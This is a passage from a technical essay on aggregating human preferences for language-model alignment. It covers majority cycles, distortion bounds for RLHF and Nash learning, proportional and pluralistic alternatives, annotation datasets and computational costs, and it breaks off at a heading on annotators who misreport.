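The case of three annotators under impartial culture shows why. They can rank three responses in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, or 1 in 18 (5.6%). If n responses are divided into separate groups of three, each group has an independent 5.6% chance of a cycle, so the probability of no cycle in any group is (17/18)^(n/3). The probability of at least one cycle is therefore at least 43% for 30 responses and 89% for 120.

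Liu and colleagues also prove that the chance of a Condorcet winner, a response that beats all the others, falls towards zero as the number of responses n grows. This matters because a cycle among poor responses would do little harm if there were still such a winner. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the chance shrinks like 1/√n for three annotators and like 1/n for any even number of annotators. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) had already established the rate for odd panels under impartial culture. The chance still falls to zero if a minority of the panel has arbitrary preferences.

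### What the random rankings assume

The theorem is correct, but it describes small panels rather than populations. Under the Luce model, the share of the population that prefers response i to response j is λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model with r = log λ. A scalar reward therefore describes the population's pairwise preferences exactly, so its majority preferences have no cycles, and ties occur only between responses with equal weights. Cycles appear only because a small panel represents the population.

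For example, if three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators produces a cycle 2.5% of the time, and a panel of 101 does so less than 0.1% of the time. The theorem instead assumes a fixed panel size and a growing number of responses of comparable quality, so there are more close contests for the panel to get wrong. Recruiting more annotators would be a natural remedy, and developers could keep the reward model.

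Impartial culture is even less like real disagreement, because it splits the population evenly on every pair, so the majorities reflect only who happened to be on the panel. Voting theorists have long regarded this as an extreme case. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* cites a work titled "The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles".

Independence is also doubtful, since annotators often judge responses by the same features. Suppose everyone places the responses on one scale from blunt to gentle, and each person prefers responses closer to their own ideal point. Duncan Black showed that an odd number of such voters cannot produce a majority cycle. The five annotators fit this pattern, with the responses ordered A, B, C from blunt to gentle.

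Real disagreement could also be worse than the Luce model allows. If three large camps held the rankings A≻B≻C, B≻C≻A and C≻A≻B, majority preferences would form a cycle however many people developers asked. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how common lasting cycles are. Liu and colleagues also caution that annotators typically rank only a few responses and that training stops before it converges.

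### Cycles among responses to one prompt

For reward models, the most important figure is how often human majorities form a cycle among responses to the same prompt, but published estimates are hard to find. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions the lack of a curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) assembled 1.3 million human comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions, but their transitivity tests concern AI judges.

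Most preference data can't be used to measure how often the rules give different answers. That requires several people to compare the same three or more responses, but each response typically appears in only one comparison. If one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, the answers can't form a cycle. But single labels from different people can form one by chance. When people are evenly split on all three pairs of three responses, one random label per pair forms a cycle a quarter of the time, even if every person is consistent.

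The Habermas Machine data are more suitable, because five people ranked the same four statements on each question. Counting the cycles in these rankings would give a first estimate of how often cycles occur, at least for statements on contested issues. If five people ranked statements at random, 6.9% of triples would be cyclic, so a much lower rate would be evidence that people's preferences have a shared structure.

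### Cycles among whole models

There is more evidence on arenas, websites where people enter a prompt and vote on the answers of two language models. A cycle in these votes means something different, because each model's record covers many prompts. Suppose everyone agrees that the models rank A≻B≻C on coding, B≻C≻A on poetry and C≻A≻B on translation. If the three tasks are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A overall, even though voters agree on every comparison. Conversely, cycles on individual prompts can cancel out in the totals.

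*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) checks four sets of arena votes, restricted to models with known prices:

| Type of model | Condorcet winner | Weak transitivity | Strong transitivity | Borda agrees with every majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | yes | yes | no | no |
| Search | yes | yes | no | no |
| Image generation | yes | no | no | no |
| Vision | yes | no | no | no |

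Borda therefore reverses at least one majority in every dataset, while Copeland, Kemeny and maximal lotteries all choose the same winner.

These conflicts can be small, as in the image-generation votes. One of the eight models beats each of the others with 60% to 74% of the vote, and it also has the highest Borda score. Below it, three models form a cycle with majorities of 52%, 52% and 51%. Distinguishing a 51% share from an even split takes roughly 10,000 votes on that pair, so sampling error could easily have produced this cycle.

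*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* uses a release of about 136,000 votes from the website LMArena, collected between April and July 2025. Among the 23 models it analyses, the maximal lottery for the pooled votes gives all the probability to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so no other model in the group beats it by a majority. There could still be majority cycles among the other models.

Pooling these votes hides differences between groups of users. People who wrote prompts in English preferred a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash, while those who wrote in Chinese, Polish or Russian preferred Gemini. The reversal is based on only 54 English comparisons and 32 in the other three languages, so it may partly be noise. The paper also describes a cycle among Spanish-speaking users, but only as a made-up example.

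An older analysis, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), did find a cycle of three models, each beating the next, in 33,000 conversations with 20 models from the same arena. Its rankings otherwise mostly matched the arena's own ratings. The evidence from arenas suggests that Borda and majority rankings often differ somewhere in the list, but much less often about which model is best. It is unknown whether this also holds for responses to a single prompt.

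### Cycles in one AI judge's answers

A language model that labels preferences can contradict itself even without disagreement between people. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes such judgements as frequently intransitive, but the rate can be low. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports a rate of 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o on one dataset, whereas coin flips would make 25% of triples cyclic. It also reports that judges produced more cycles when they wrote out their reasoning first, although their verdicts became more accurate. Models newer than GPT-4o may behave differently.

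Averages can also hide where the cycles occur. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four AI judges compared eight systems' summaries of each of 30 documents. For the median document, no judge produced any cycles. Most of the cycles came from a few documents whose summaries differed only subtly, and removing them hardly improved the overall ranking. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) adds a graded measure based on the judge's probabilities, because a simple count gives a near-tie the same weight as a firm contradiction.

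Some cycles may have a more systematic cause. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), a model can switch between several coherent orderings from one answer to the next. Pooling its answers can then create a cycle, just as pooling the votes of three consistent annotators can, and collecting more answers would not remove it.

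## Preference strength, average welfare and minorities

Majority rules count how many annotators prefer one response to another and ignore how much each of them cares. Suppose a utility between 0 and 1 measures how satisfied an annotator is with a response. The five annotators, three of whom rank A≻B≻C and two B≻C≻A, could have either of these sets of utilities:

| | Utility of A / B / C to each of the three | Utility of A / B / C to each of the two | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C |
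|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case | 1 / 0.9 / 0 | 0 / 1 / 0.5 | 3 | 4.7 | 1 |
| Second case | 1 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.8 / 1 / 0.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 |

In the first case, the three barely prefer A to B, while A is worthless to the other two, so B has the higher total. In the second, the three care a great deal about getting A and the other two would be happy with anything, so A's total is twice B's. The rankings are identical in both cases, so no rule that uses only rankings can pick the better response each time. Copeland, Kemeny and the maximal lottery return A, which is wrong in the first case. Borda returns B, which is wrong in the second case because the minority's two-rank gap between B and A is worth only 0.2.

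A lottery can reduce the worst-case loss in welfare. A policy that answers A 58% of the time and B 42% achieves about 79% of the best total in either case. Always answering A achieves only 64% in the first case, and always answering B only 50% in the second.

Calling an answer wrong here assumes that the goal is to maximize total or, equivalently, average utility. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) supports this goal with John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem, which assumes that the preferences of each person and of society between gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility. If society also treats everyone alike and is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is, it must rank options by the sum of individual utilities.

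The theorem doesn't include a method for putting different people's utilities on the same scale. One convention sets each person's utility to 0 for their worst response and 1 for their best. Under this convention, the two annotators' utilities in the second case become 0, 1 and 0.5, and A still leads B by 3 to 2.3. So the contrast between the two cases remains when everyone's utilities cover the same range.

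### How much average utility a rule can lose

Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a rule achieves. It is 1 for a rule that always finds the best option and 2 for a rule that at worst loses half the achievable utility. If the two cases above were the only possibilities, the distortion would be 1.57 for always answering A, 2 for always answering B, and 1.27 for the 58–42 lottery.

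Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate the distortion of RLHF and Nash learning. They give every annotator their own utilities between 0 and 1, and assume that an annotator prefers a to b with probability

σ(η · (u(a) − u(b))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to each person separately. The parameter η measures how decisively annotators choose. Someone for whom a is worth 1 and b is worth 0 still picks b 27% of the time when η = 1, but almost never when η = 10.

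This randomness helps because people who care little answer inconsistently, so their answers partly cancel out. With η = 5, A wins only 38% of its comparisons with B in the first case, since the three who slightly prefer A often choose B. In the second case, A wins 70%. Borda and the majority rules therefore all choose the better response in both cases. As η increases, annotators become more decisive and their answers no longer reveal how strong their preferences are. The majority rules stop choosing the better response in the first case once η exceeds about 16, and Borda does so in the second once η exceeds about 19.

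Gölz and colleagues prove that, without a KL limit, Nash learning has a distortion of exactly

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. No rule can guarantee less if each annotator answers one comparison. RLHF without a KL limit chooses the Borda winner, and its distortion is at most the square of this expression. For large η, it is at least about η, so the true figure lies somewhere between η and the order of η².

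| η | Chance of choosing the better response when utilities differ by 0.1 | Nash learning, and the minimum for any rule | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The proof for Nash learning is short. The curve σ is steepest when two utilities are equal and flattens as the gap widens. It follows that if a response x has average utility U(x) and a response y has average utility U(y), then

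P(x≻y) − ½ ≤ (η/4) · U(x) − (σ(η) − ½) · U(y).

The same inequality holds for policies. When x is the Nash policy and y is the policy with the highest average utility, the left side is at least zero, because the Nash policy wins at least half its comparisons with every other policy. Rearranging gives the bound.

The argument requires only a response that beats or ties the best one, so it also applies to Copeland and Kemeny whenever there is a Condorcet winner. When majority preferences form a cycle, the Copeland winner may lose to the best response, but it always beats or ties some third response that beats or ties the best one. Applying the inequality twice gives the squared bound. For Kemeny the chain can be longer, which makes the guarantee from this argument weaker. Unlike the lottery, rules that return a ranking therefore achieve the optimal bound only when majorities are consistent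 enough.

An example with η = 10 shows why no rule can do better. Suppose 4.8% of annotators give one special response a utility of 1 and every other response 0, while everyone else gives the special response 0 and each of the others 0.01. The minority almost always chooses the special response. The majority is nearly indifferent and rejects it only 52.5% of the time, so the special response wins half its comparisons overall. All the other pairs split evenly too. The special response has an average utility of about 0.048, compared with about 0.0095 for the others, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from them, so a rule choosing among hundreds of responses is unlikely to pick it.

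If each annotator answers several comparisons, a rule could in principle detect annotators who consistently favour the same response. The lower bound then applies only to rules, such as Borda and maximal lotteries, that give little or no probability to a response that loses to every other response by majority vote.

These are worst-case ratios, and they depend on where the zero of the utility scale is set. Adding 1 to every utility in the second case would lower the ratio for choosing B from 2 to about 1.3. The model also assumes that inconsistent answers mean weak preferences. Someone comparing two sets of medical instructions may answer almost at random because the difference is hard to see, even though it matters a lot to them.

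### Staying close to the starting model

Because developers keep the trained policy close to the starting model, Gölz and colleagues also compare each method with the best policy within the same KL distance of that model. The bound on Nash learning's distortion holds for any starting model, KL limit or mix of comparisons, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with η.

Their construction has three responses, a, b and c. In one possible version with η = 10, almost all annotators assign utilities of 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c, but two in 10,000 assign 1 to b and 0 to both a and c. Developers sample c at least 21,000 times as often as a or b, so nearly all the evidence about a and b comes from comparisons with c. Both lose almost every time, but b loses slightly less often because the few annotators who favor it always choose it. The reward model therefore ranks b above a.

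This would be harmless if the policy could produce c, which has the highest reward and average utility. But suppose the starting model almost never produces c and the KL limit keeps c rare. RLHF then moves nearly all the probability to b, even though a's average utility is about 500 times b's 0.0002. If developers choose the two responses in each comparison in a correlated way, the distortion has no upper limit even when η is fixed.

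Oko, Ulichney and colleagues argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that such losses come from a mismatch between the comparison data and the starting model and are not inherent in RLHF. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, where extreme values are capped. Let B be an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model produces it. For a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order ηB, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order η, which is optimal apart from a constant factor.

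Because B is a logarithm, it grows slowly. If the two frequencies differ by a factor of at most 1,000, B is about 6.9. The summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers, and their results are compatible because the earlier paper allows any combination of comparison data and starting model and doesn't clip the rewards, while the later one clips them and measures the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues had left the matched case open.

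The welfare argument for abandoning a scalar reward thus depends on where the comparisons come from. If developers sample both responses from the starting model, RLHF with clipping should give them a welfare guarantee of the same order as Nash learning does. The argument is stronger when they reuse comparisons of other models' answers, since those models may often write answers that their own model rarely produces.

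### When 51% decide everything

Average welfare can be high even when a minority gets nothing. In the first case above, A gives the two who rank it last a utility of 0, while in the second case it is also good for them. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that with two responses and no KL penalty, RLHF and Nash learning always produce the larger group's favourite, even if that group is only slightly larger.

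The objection therefore applies to the standard method as well as to majority rules, and it becomes more serious when the same people lose repeatedly. Most people will sometimes be in the majority if different prompts divide annotators differently, but if the same 51% and 49% disagree on a hundred prompts, the 49% lose every time.

On any one prompt, giving everyone a response other than the majority's choice would disappoint more people. This defense of majority rule doesn't address cases where the same people lose on many prompts, and it assumes that everyone must get the same response. The alternatives below relax different parts of this setup.

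### Proportional rankings

The squared Kemeny rule still returns one ranking, which a scalar reward can represent. It minimises the sum of the squared distances to the annotators' rankings, where distance is the number of pairs ordered differently. For the five annotators, A≻B≻C is at distance 0 from three rankings and 2 from the other two, for a total of 2 · 2² = 8. B≻A≻C is at distance 1 from all five, for a total of 5, the lowest of any ranking. The two groups disagree about A against B and A against C, and B≻A≻C follows the minority on the first pair and the majority on the second.

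Lederer and colleagues prove that when there are only two different rankings, squared Kemeny lets each group win a number of disputed pairs proportional to its size, rounded to a whole number. In their example, a ranking of six hotels by price and another by review score disagree on ten pairs. If price has a weight of 70%, squared Kemeny follows price on seven of those pairs and reviews on three, whereas Kemeny follows price on all ten. Squared Kemeny is the only rule that satisfies the axioms in Young and Levenglick's theorem when this form of proportionality replaces the Condorcet property and a mild continuity condition is added.

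The guarantee is looser when annotators hold many different rankings. If a share α of annotators hold the same ranking, its distance from the result is at most √((1−α)/α) times the maximum possible distance. For a group of 80%, this is half the maximum. For a group of 50% or less, this bound guarantees nothing, although Lederer and colleagues give other bounds that are tighter when there are many responses.

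Young and Levenglick dismissed the squared rule because it doesn't follow majorities. In the five-annotator example, it places B above A even though three of the five prefer A. It also rewards misreporting. If two of those three falsely rank C above B, the result changes to A≻B≻C, which those two prefer. The same lie worked under Borda but is unnecessary under Kemeny.

A more practical objection for language models is that a trained policy mostly produces the top-ranked responses, so a minority gains little from winning some pairs further down. When there are only two responses, squared Kemeny gives the same result as majority rule, and 51% is still enough to win. Lederer and colleagues' best examples involve someone who will read the whole list, such as a hiring committee that doesn't know which candidates will accept an offer.

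### Proportional lotteries

Kim and colleagues assign probabilities to the options instead of ranking them. They group annotators by first choice and require that each group's favourite receive a probability of at least some fixed fraction of the group's share of the population. They call this population-proportional alignment. Random dictatorship meets the requirement perfectly, but it requires data on people's first choices, which pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

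They therefore use an upper bound. Everyone who ranks a first also prefers a to its toughest rival, so the share of annotators who rank a first can be no larger than

u(a) = the smallest value of P(a≻b) over all other responses b.

The policy produces each response with probability proportional to u. For the five annotators, u is 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so the policy produces A 60% of the time and B 40%. For the eleven annotators' cycle, it produces A, B and C with probabilities 5/11, 4/11 and 2/11, which are their shares of first choices. The maximal lottery gave them probabilities of 7/11, 1/11 and 3/11.

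The bound is not always exact. Suppose half the annotators rank A≻C≻B and half rank B≻C≻A. Every pair splits evenly, so each response gets a probability of one third, although nobody ranks C first. The pairs would also split evenly if half ranked A≻B≻C and half C≻B≻A, and then C would be the first choice of half the population. A rule that uses only pairwise comparisons must treat these two populations the same way, so equal probabilities are the safest choice. Each group's favourite then gets two thirds of the group's proportional share. Kim and colleagues prove that with m responses, no such rule can guarantee every group more than 2/m of its share.

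A policy that always chooses a Condorcet winner cannot be proportional in this sense, because it gives no probability to the responses that other people like most. Kim and colleagues add a parameter that moves the policy gradually from proportionality towards the response with the largest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

In their tests on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy beat a random film only 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice and 77% for Nash learning's. But it chose the worst-served group's favourite 49% as often as the group's size would justify, while the other two methods never chose it. The researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on preferences about expertise and style. There the proportional method lost less than one percentage point against DPO, but on expertise it also gained little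 proportionality. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 supplied the comparisons and classified the responses, so this test provides little evidence about human groups.

A majoritarian can reply that the proportional policy gives fewer people their first choice, which is a stronger argument than its lower win rate. Among the five annotators, always answering A gives 60% their first choice. The proportional policy gives the larger group its favourite 60% of the time and the smaller group its favourite 40% of the time, so on average 52% get their first choice. Each group's favourite is given a fair share of the time, but often to people in the other group.

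However, the proportional policy is a reasonable hedge when nobody knows how strongly people feel. In both cases at the start of this section, its expected total utility is 3.68, about 80% of the best achievable. Majority rule does worse than this in the first case and better in the second.

### Several reward functions instead of one

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) keep scalar rewards but train several. Each reward function has a weight, and the collection is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses a and b, the total weight of the functions that score a above b equals the share of annotators who prefer a to b. Two functions suffice for the five annotators, one with weight 0.6 that ranks A≻B≻C and one with weight 0.4 that ranks B≻C≻A.

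Finding a perfectly calibrated collection is NP-hard even for a single prompt. But a mean squared error of ε requires only on the order of 1/ε functions, however many annotators there are. Developers can also remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often, which worsens calibration only to a limited extent.

The practical method trains reward models one after another, each on the part of the vote shares that the earlier ones failed to explain. The researchers tested it on four datasets with several labels per comparison. The labels in one dataset came from scoring models rather than people. Collections of two to four models, built on Meta's Llama-3-8B, already matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward that counts each pair as wholly won or lost. This is a weak baseline, because a Bradley–Terry reward can also predict a 60–40 split for a pair,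 and the comparison ignores such predictions.

A majoritarian can object that the collection of reward functions postpones the decision, because someone still has to choose which function determines the answer when the assistant must give only one. Holding a vote among the functions brings back majority rule. If the developer instead draws a function at random, the policy resembles the proportional lottery, with the same advantages and disadvantages. The collection is most useful when no collective choice is needed, for example when users can pick the version that suits them.

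*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards* also limits its own proposal, arguing that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population on highly contested or sensitive issues. And matching every pair doesn't guarantee the right share of first choices among three or more responses, as the evenly split populations above show.

### Different answers for different groups

If an assistant has information about its users, it can avoid part of the conflict. Suppose half the users value one response at 1 and another at 0, and the other half have the reverse preferences. Giving every user the same lottery over the two responses yields an average utility of 0.5, while giving each half its favourite yields 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this setting. The developer names the groups in advance, and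 one person can belong to several.

The method trains one policy that takes a user's group memberships into account. As data accumulate, no fixed lottery beats it by more than a small margin on average within any group. The bound of about η/2 then holds for every group at once, measured against that group's own best lottery. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite and the KL limit allows the policy to produce it, the group's distortion approaches 1. The amount of data needed grows only slowly with the number of groups, but the policy takes longer to serve small groups well.

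Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training it on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. This suggests that some of the harm to minorities comes from giving everyone the same lottery rather than from comparing responses by majority. The method can't help a minority that the developer didn't name, or one whose members the assistant can't identify. It also doesn't improve the worst-case guarantee when group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

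### What richer questions would reveal

When each annotator makes only one comparison, an even split on a pair of responses looks the same whether nobody cares or two camps care intensely. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that this rules out aiming for the highest average welfare or for more egalitarian goals. For example, a response worth 2 to everyone has the same average as one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. A developer might prefer the first because it leaves nobody badly off, but a single comparison from each person cannot show which response is which.

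They report that two comparisons per annotator can be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences if the preferences have a suitable structure, such as being linear in known features. The evenly split populations show how a second comparison helps when each person compares C with A and C with B. If half rank A≻C≻B and half B≻C≻A, everyone prefers C to exactly one of the other two. If half rank A≻B≻C and half C≻B≻A, each person prefers C to both or to neither. Each question splits 50–50 in both populations, so the developer has to record which answers came from the same person to tell the populations apart.

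Asking people to pick the best of three responses also distinguishes the two populations, because C never wins in the first and wins half the time in the second. The time someone takes to choose can also carry information about how strong their preference is, without any additional questions.

Rankings alone would still not distinguish the two cases with five annotators, because everyone's ranking is the same in both, but a question about gambles could. The three who rank A≻B≻C could be asked to choose between B for certain and a gamble that gives them A with a probability of one third and C otherwise. In the first case, B is worth 0.9 to them and the gamble 0.33, so they take B. In the second, B is worth only 0.1, so they take the gamble. If everyone's utilities run from 0 for their worst response to 1 for their best, A's total is 3, and B's is 2 plus three times what B is worth to each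 of the three. B therefore has the higher total exactly when it is worth more than a third to them, which is also when they choose it over the gamble.

Such questions are harder to answer than ordinary comparisons, and they give annotators a reason to exaggerate. If the three in the first case claimed that B was worth no more to them than C, B's total would fall from 4.7 to 2, and A would win with 3.

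## What majority methods need in data and computation

Copeland RLHF needs several votes on each pair. The Soft Kemeny loss and Nash learning can use a single vote on each of many similar pairs, if the model generalises well enough to estimate what share of people prefer each response. The last column of the table gives the number of model runs needed to compare 16 responses to one prompt.

| Method | Output | Votes needed per pair | Loss, if rewards are linear | Model runs for 16 responses |
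|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry on every vote | scalar reward | one | convex | 16 |
| Bradley–Terry on majority labels | scalar reward | several | convex | 16 |
| Soft Kemeny | scalar reward | one | not convex | 16 |
| Nash learning | policy, no scalar reward | one | none; training solves a game | 120 |

### How many votes reveal a majority

Suppose a share p of the population, more than half, prefers response a to response b, and a developer asks n people at random, where n is odd. Most of them choose a with probability

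Σ C(n, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(n − j), summed over all j greater than n/2,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of n.

| Votes on the pair | Correct majority if 55% prefer a | Correct majority if 60% prefer a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 64.8% |
| 5 | 59.3% | 68.3% |
| 11 | 63.3% | 75.3% |

When 80% of people prefer the same response in a pair, three votes give the right majority label 90% of the time. When only 60% agree, even eleven votes give the wrong label a quarter of the time. Getting 95% of labels right takes about 65 votes per pair at 60% agreement and about 270 at 55%. Errors are therefore concentrated in close pairs, where following the minority disappoints only slightly more people than following the majority.

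A fourth vote does not make the label more accurate than three if a coin toss settles ties. On a pair that splits people 60–40, four votes tie 35% of the time, and the label is right 64.8% of the time with either three or four votes. A developer can also get the same majority as asking all three people by asking the third only when the first two disagree, which happens on 48% of such pairs.

Finding a Condorcet winner is harder than finding the majority preference on a single pair, because the winner has to beat every other response. Suppose 60% of people prefer one response to each of three others, and different people judge each pair. With five votes per pair, that response wins the vote in all three pairs 32% of the time, and with eleven votes per pair it does so 43% of the time. Lambert estimates that each human judgement costs a dollar or more, so five votes on each of 100,000 pairs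 would cost at least $500,000.

### What public datasets record

Few public datasets have enough annotators rating the same items to show majorities. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces one, Community Alignment, and compares it with the older HH-RLHF and PRISM datasets. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes a dataset created by more than 13,000 volunteers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset from NVIDIA, and *Diverging Preferences* analyses its predecessor, HelpSteer2, and MultiPref.

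| Dataset | Size | People judging the same item | Individual votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 169,352 comparisons | one | not separated by annotator |
| PRISM | 27,172 comparisons | one | separated by annotator |
| OpenAssistant | 10,968 complete conversation trees | several | merged into one ranking |
| MultiPref | about 10,000 pairs | four | published later |
| HelpSteer2 | about 12,000 pairs | three to five | published later |
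| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 pairs | three to five | reduced to the three that agree most |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | at least ten on 2,582 prompts | separated by annotator |

OpenAssistant already uses a majority method, merging volunteers' rankings with a variant of Nicolaus Tideman's ranked pairs rule. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from the widest margin to the narrowest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. For the eleven annotators, it accepts B over C and A over B, then rejects C over A, so it returns A≻B≻C, as Kemeny does. According to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, the rule always chooses a Condorcet winner and is unaffected by clones. It is also much easier to compute than Kemeny. But a merged ranking doesn't show how large each majority was, so it isn't enough to compute a maximal lottery.

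HelpSteer3-Preference loses information in a different way. Its annotators rate each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The researchers keep the three ratings that agree most, drop the pair if these differ by more than 2, and round their average to a whole number. Ratings of −2, −2, −2, 2 and 2 are therefore reduced to three identical votes, which makes a 3–2 split look unanimous. Ratings of −1, −1 and 1 average to −⅓ and count as a tie, although two of the three annotators prefer the first response. The researchers exclude ties when they train reward models.

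This kind of filtering makes annotators appear to agree more than they do. Wang and colleagues report an agreement score (weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement) of 0.878 for HelpSteer2's preference ratings after filtering. *Diverging Preferences* reports 0.389 with every annotation kept. The two scores come from different questions to annotators, so filtering may not explain the whole gap.

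The same study found opposing preferences on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, not counting pairs on which everyone was close to indifferent. Based on a manual examination of samples of these pairs, the study attributed over 75% of the disagreements to factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. Discarding disputed pairs as mistakes therefore removes many of the cases where the choice of aggregation rule matters.

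Community Alignment has the most overlap, but its annotators only choose the best of four responses, so the data don't show how they compare the other three. If the eleven annotators named only their favourites, A would get five votes, B four and C two. Counting each vote as a win over every other response would make A beat C by 5 to 2, although C beats A by 6 to 5 in the full rankings. Majorities counted this way always follow the number of first choices, so they can never form a cycle. Measuring cycles requires full rankings or separate votes on each pair.

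### Predicting majorities that nobody observed

Nine responses to one prompt form 36 pairs, and a trained policy soon produces responses that no annotator has seen. Developers therefore have to use a model to predict most majority preferences, which adds its own errors.

Suppose a preference model predicts the majority correctly on 90% of pairs, with independent errors. It then correctly predicts all of a Condorcet winner's victories 73% of the time among four responses, but only 21% of the time among 16. Its errors can also produce false cycles, which a scalar reward can't. If the true majorities are a≻b, b≻c and a≻c, the predictions form a cycle when only the last is wrong or only the last is right, which happens with probability 0.9² · 0.1 + 0.1² · 0.9, or 9%.

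The methods also differ in how accurate the predictions have to be. Copeland needs only the direction of each majority, while Kemeny and maximal lotteries also need the margins. In the eleven annotators' cycle, 54.5% prefer C to A, so underestimating this share by five percentage points would give A all the lottery's probability. Underestimating B's majority over C by the same amount would only lower A's probability from 64% to about 60%.

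Current reward models predict margins poorly. *Diverging Preferences* tested Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on MultiPref. The model gave its preferred response an average probability of 84% on pairs where annotators agreed, and still 76% on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

More votes can't fill gaps in the set of responses. *Cultivating Pluralism* compares responses that 21 language models generated independently with sets of four that a single model wrote when asked to reflect diverse values. An AI judge labelled which response better matched a given set of values, such as traditional or secular ones, and the researchers trained models on the labels. With independent responses, the fine-tuned models beat their starting versions only about as often as chance. With the deliberately varied responses, they won around 70–90% of the time. Because the same judge labelled the data and scored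 the results, this is evidence about the effect of varying the responses and only weak evidence about human majorities. But it suggests that some of an annotation budget is better spent on varied responses than on extra votes.

### The cost of comparing responses

Lambert says even standard RLHF needs far more computation, data and time than training on worked examples. Copeland and Kemeny add little computation to it, because they change only the labels or the loss. Developers can also store the finished model's rewards and reuse them for filtering training data or for best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

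A pairwise preference model compares responses two at a time, so comparing every pair among sixteen responses takes 120 runs, or 240 if developers average both orders. If the prompt is 500 tokens long and so is each response, scoring the responses separately requires processing 16,000 tokens. Comparing every pair requires 180,000, or 360,000 in both orders.

Developers can avoid most of these comparisons when there is a Condorcet winner. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, and a Condorcet winner always wins it. Comparing the champion with the 11 responses it hasn't met shows whether it is the Condorcet winner. If it loses any of them, there is no Condorcet winner, and computing the lottery requires comparing the remaining pairs.

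Another option is to give each response two numbers, x and y, and predict that a beats b when x(a)y(b) − y(a)x(b) is positive. Three responses spaced evenly around a circle then form a cycle. This takes less computation than having the network read every pair, because the network runs once per response and the comparisons are simple arithmetic. However, two numbers per response can't represent every pattern of majorities.

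Self-play adds computation during training. Standard RLHF can learn from a single response and its reward, while Nash-MD also samples a response from its opponent, a mixture of the current and reference policies. If developers form this mixture token by token, both policies have to run for each token. With SPO, eight sampled responses require 28 pairwise comparisons instead of eight rewards. The win rates also go out of date whenever the opponent changes.

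### Losses with more than one valley

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global one, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. With linear rewards, the Bradley–Terry loss is convex whether developers train on individual votes or on majority labels, but the Soft Kemeny loss is not.

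For example, suppose the reward is θ times a response's length. In one comparison, three people choose a response that is one unit longer than the alternative. In another, two people choose a response that is three units shorter. A positive θ agrees with three votes and a negative θ with two, so Kemeny's rule requires a positive θ. At a temperature of 1, the Soft Kemeny loss is

3σ(−θ) + 2σ(3θ).

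The loss approaches its lowest value, 2, as θ grows, but it also has a local minimum of 2.22 at θ ≈ −0.63. Gradient descent from θ = 0 converges to this local minimum because the difference of three units has more influence on the first steps. Starting from θ = 2 leads to the correct sign. The Bradley–Terry loss has a single minimum, at θ ≈ −0.30, so its result is the same from any starting point but has the wrong sign by Kemeny's standard.

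Developers can train from several starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss, but each extra run takes more computation and none guarantees the best result. The contrast with Bradley–Terry is less sharp in real reward models, because the Bradley–Terry loss isn't convex in a neural network's parameters either. Its gradient still doesn't vanish on badly misordered pairs, whereas Soft Kemeny's does.

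### Annotators who misreport

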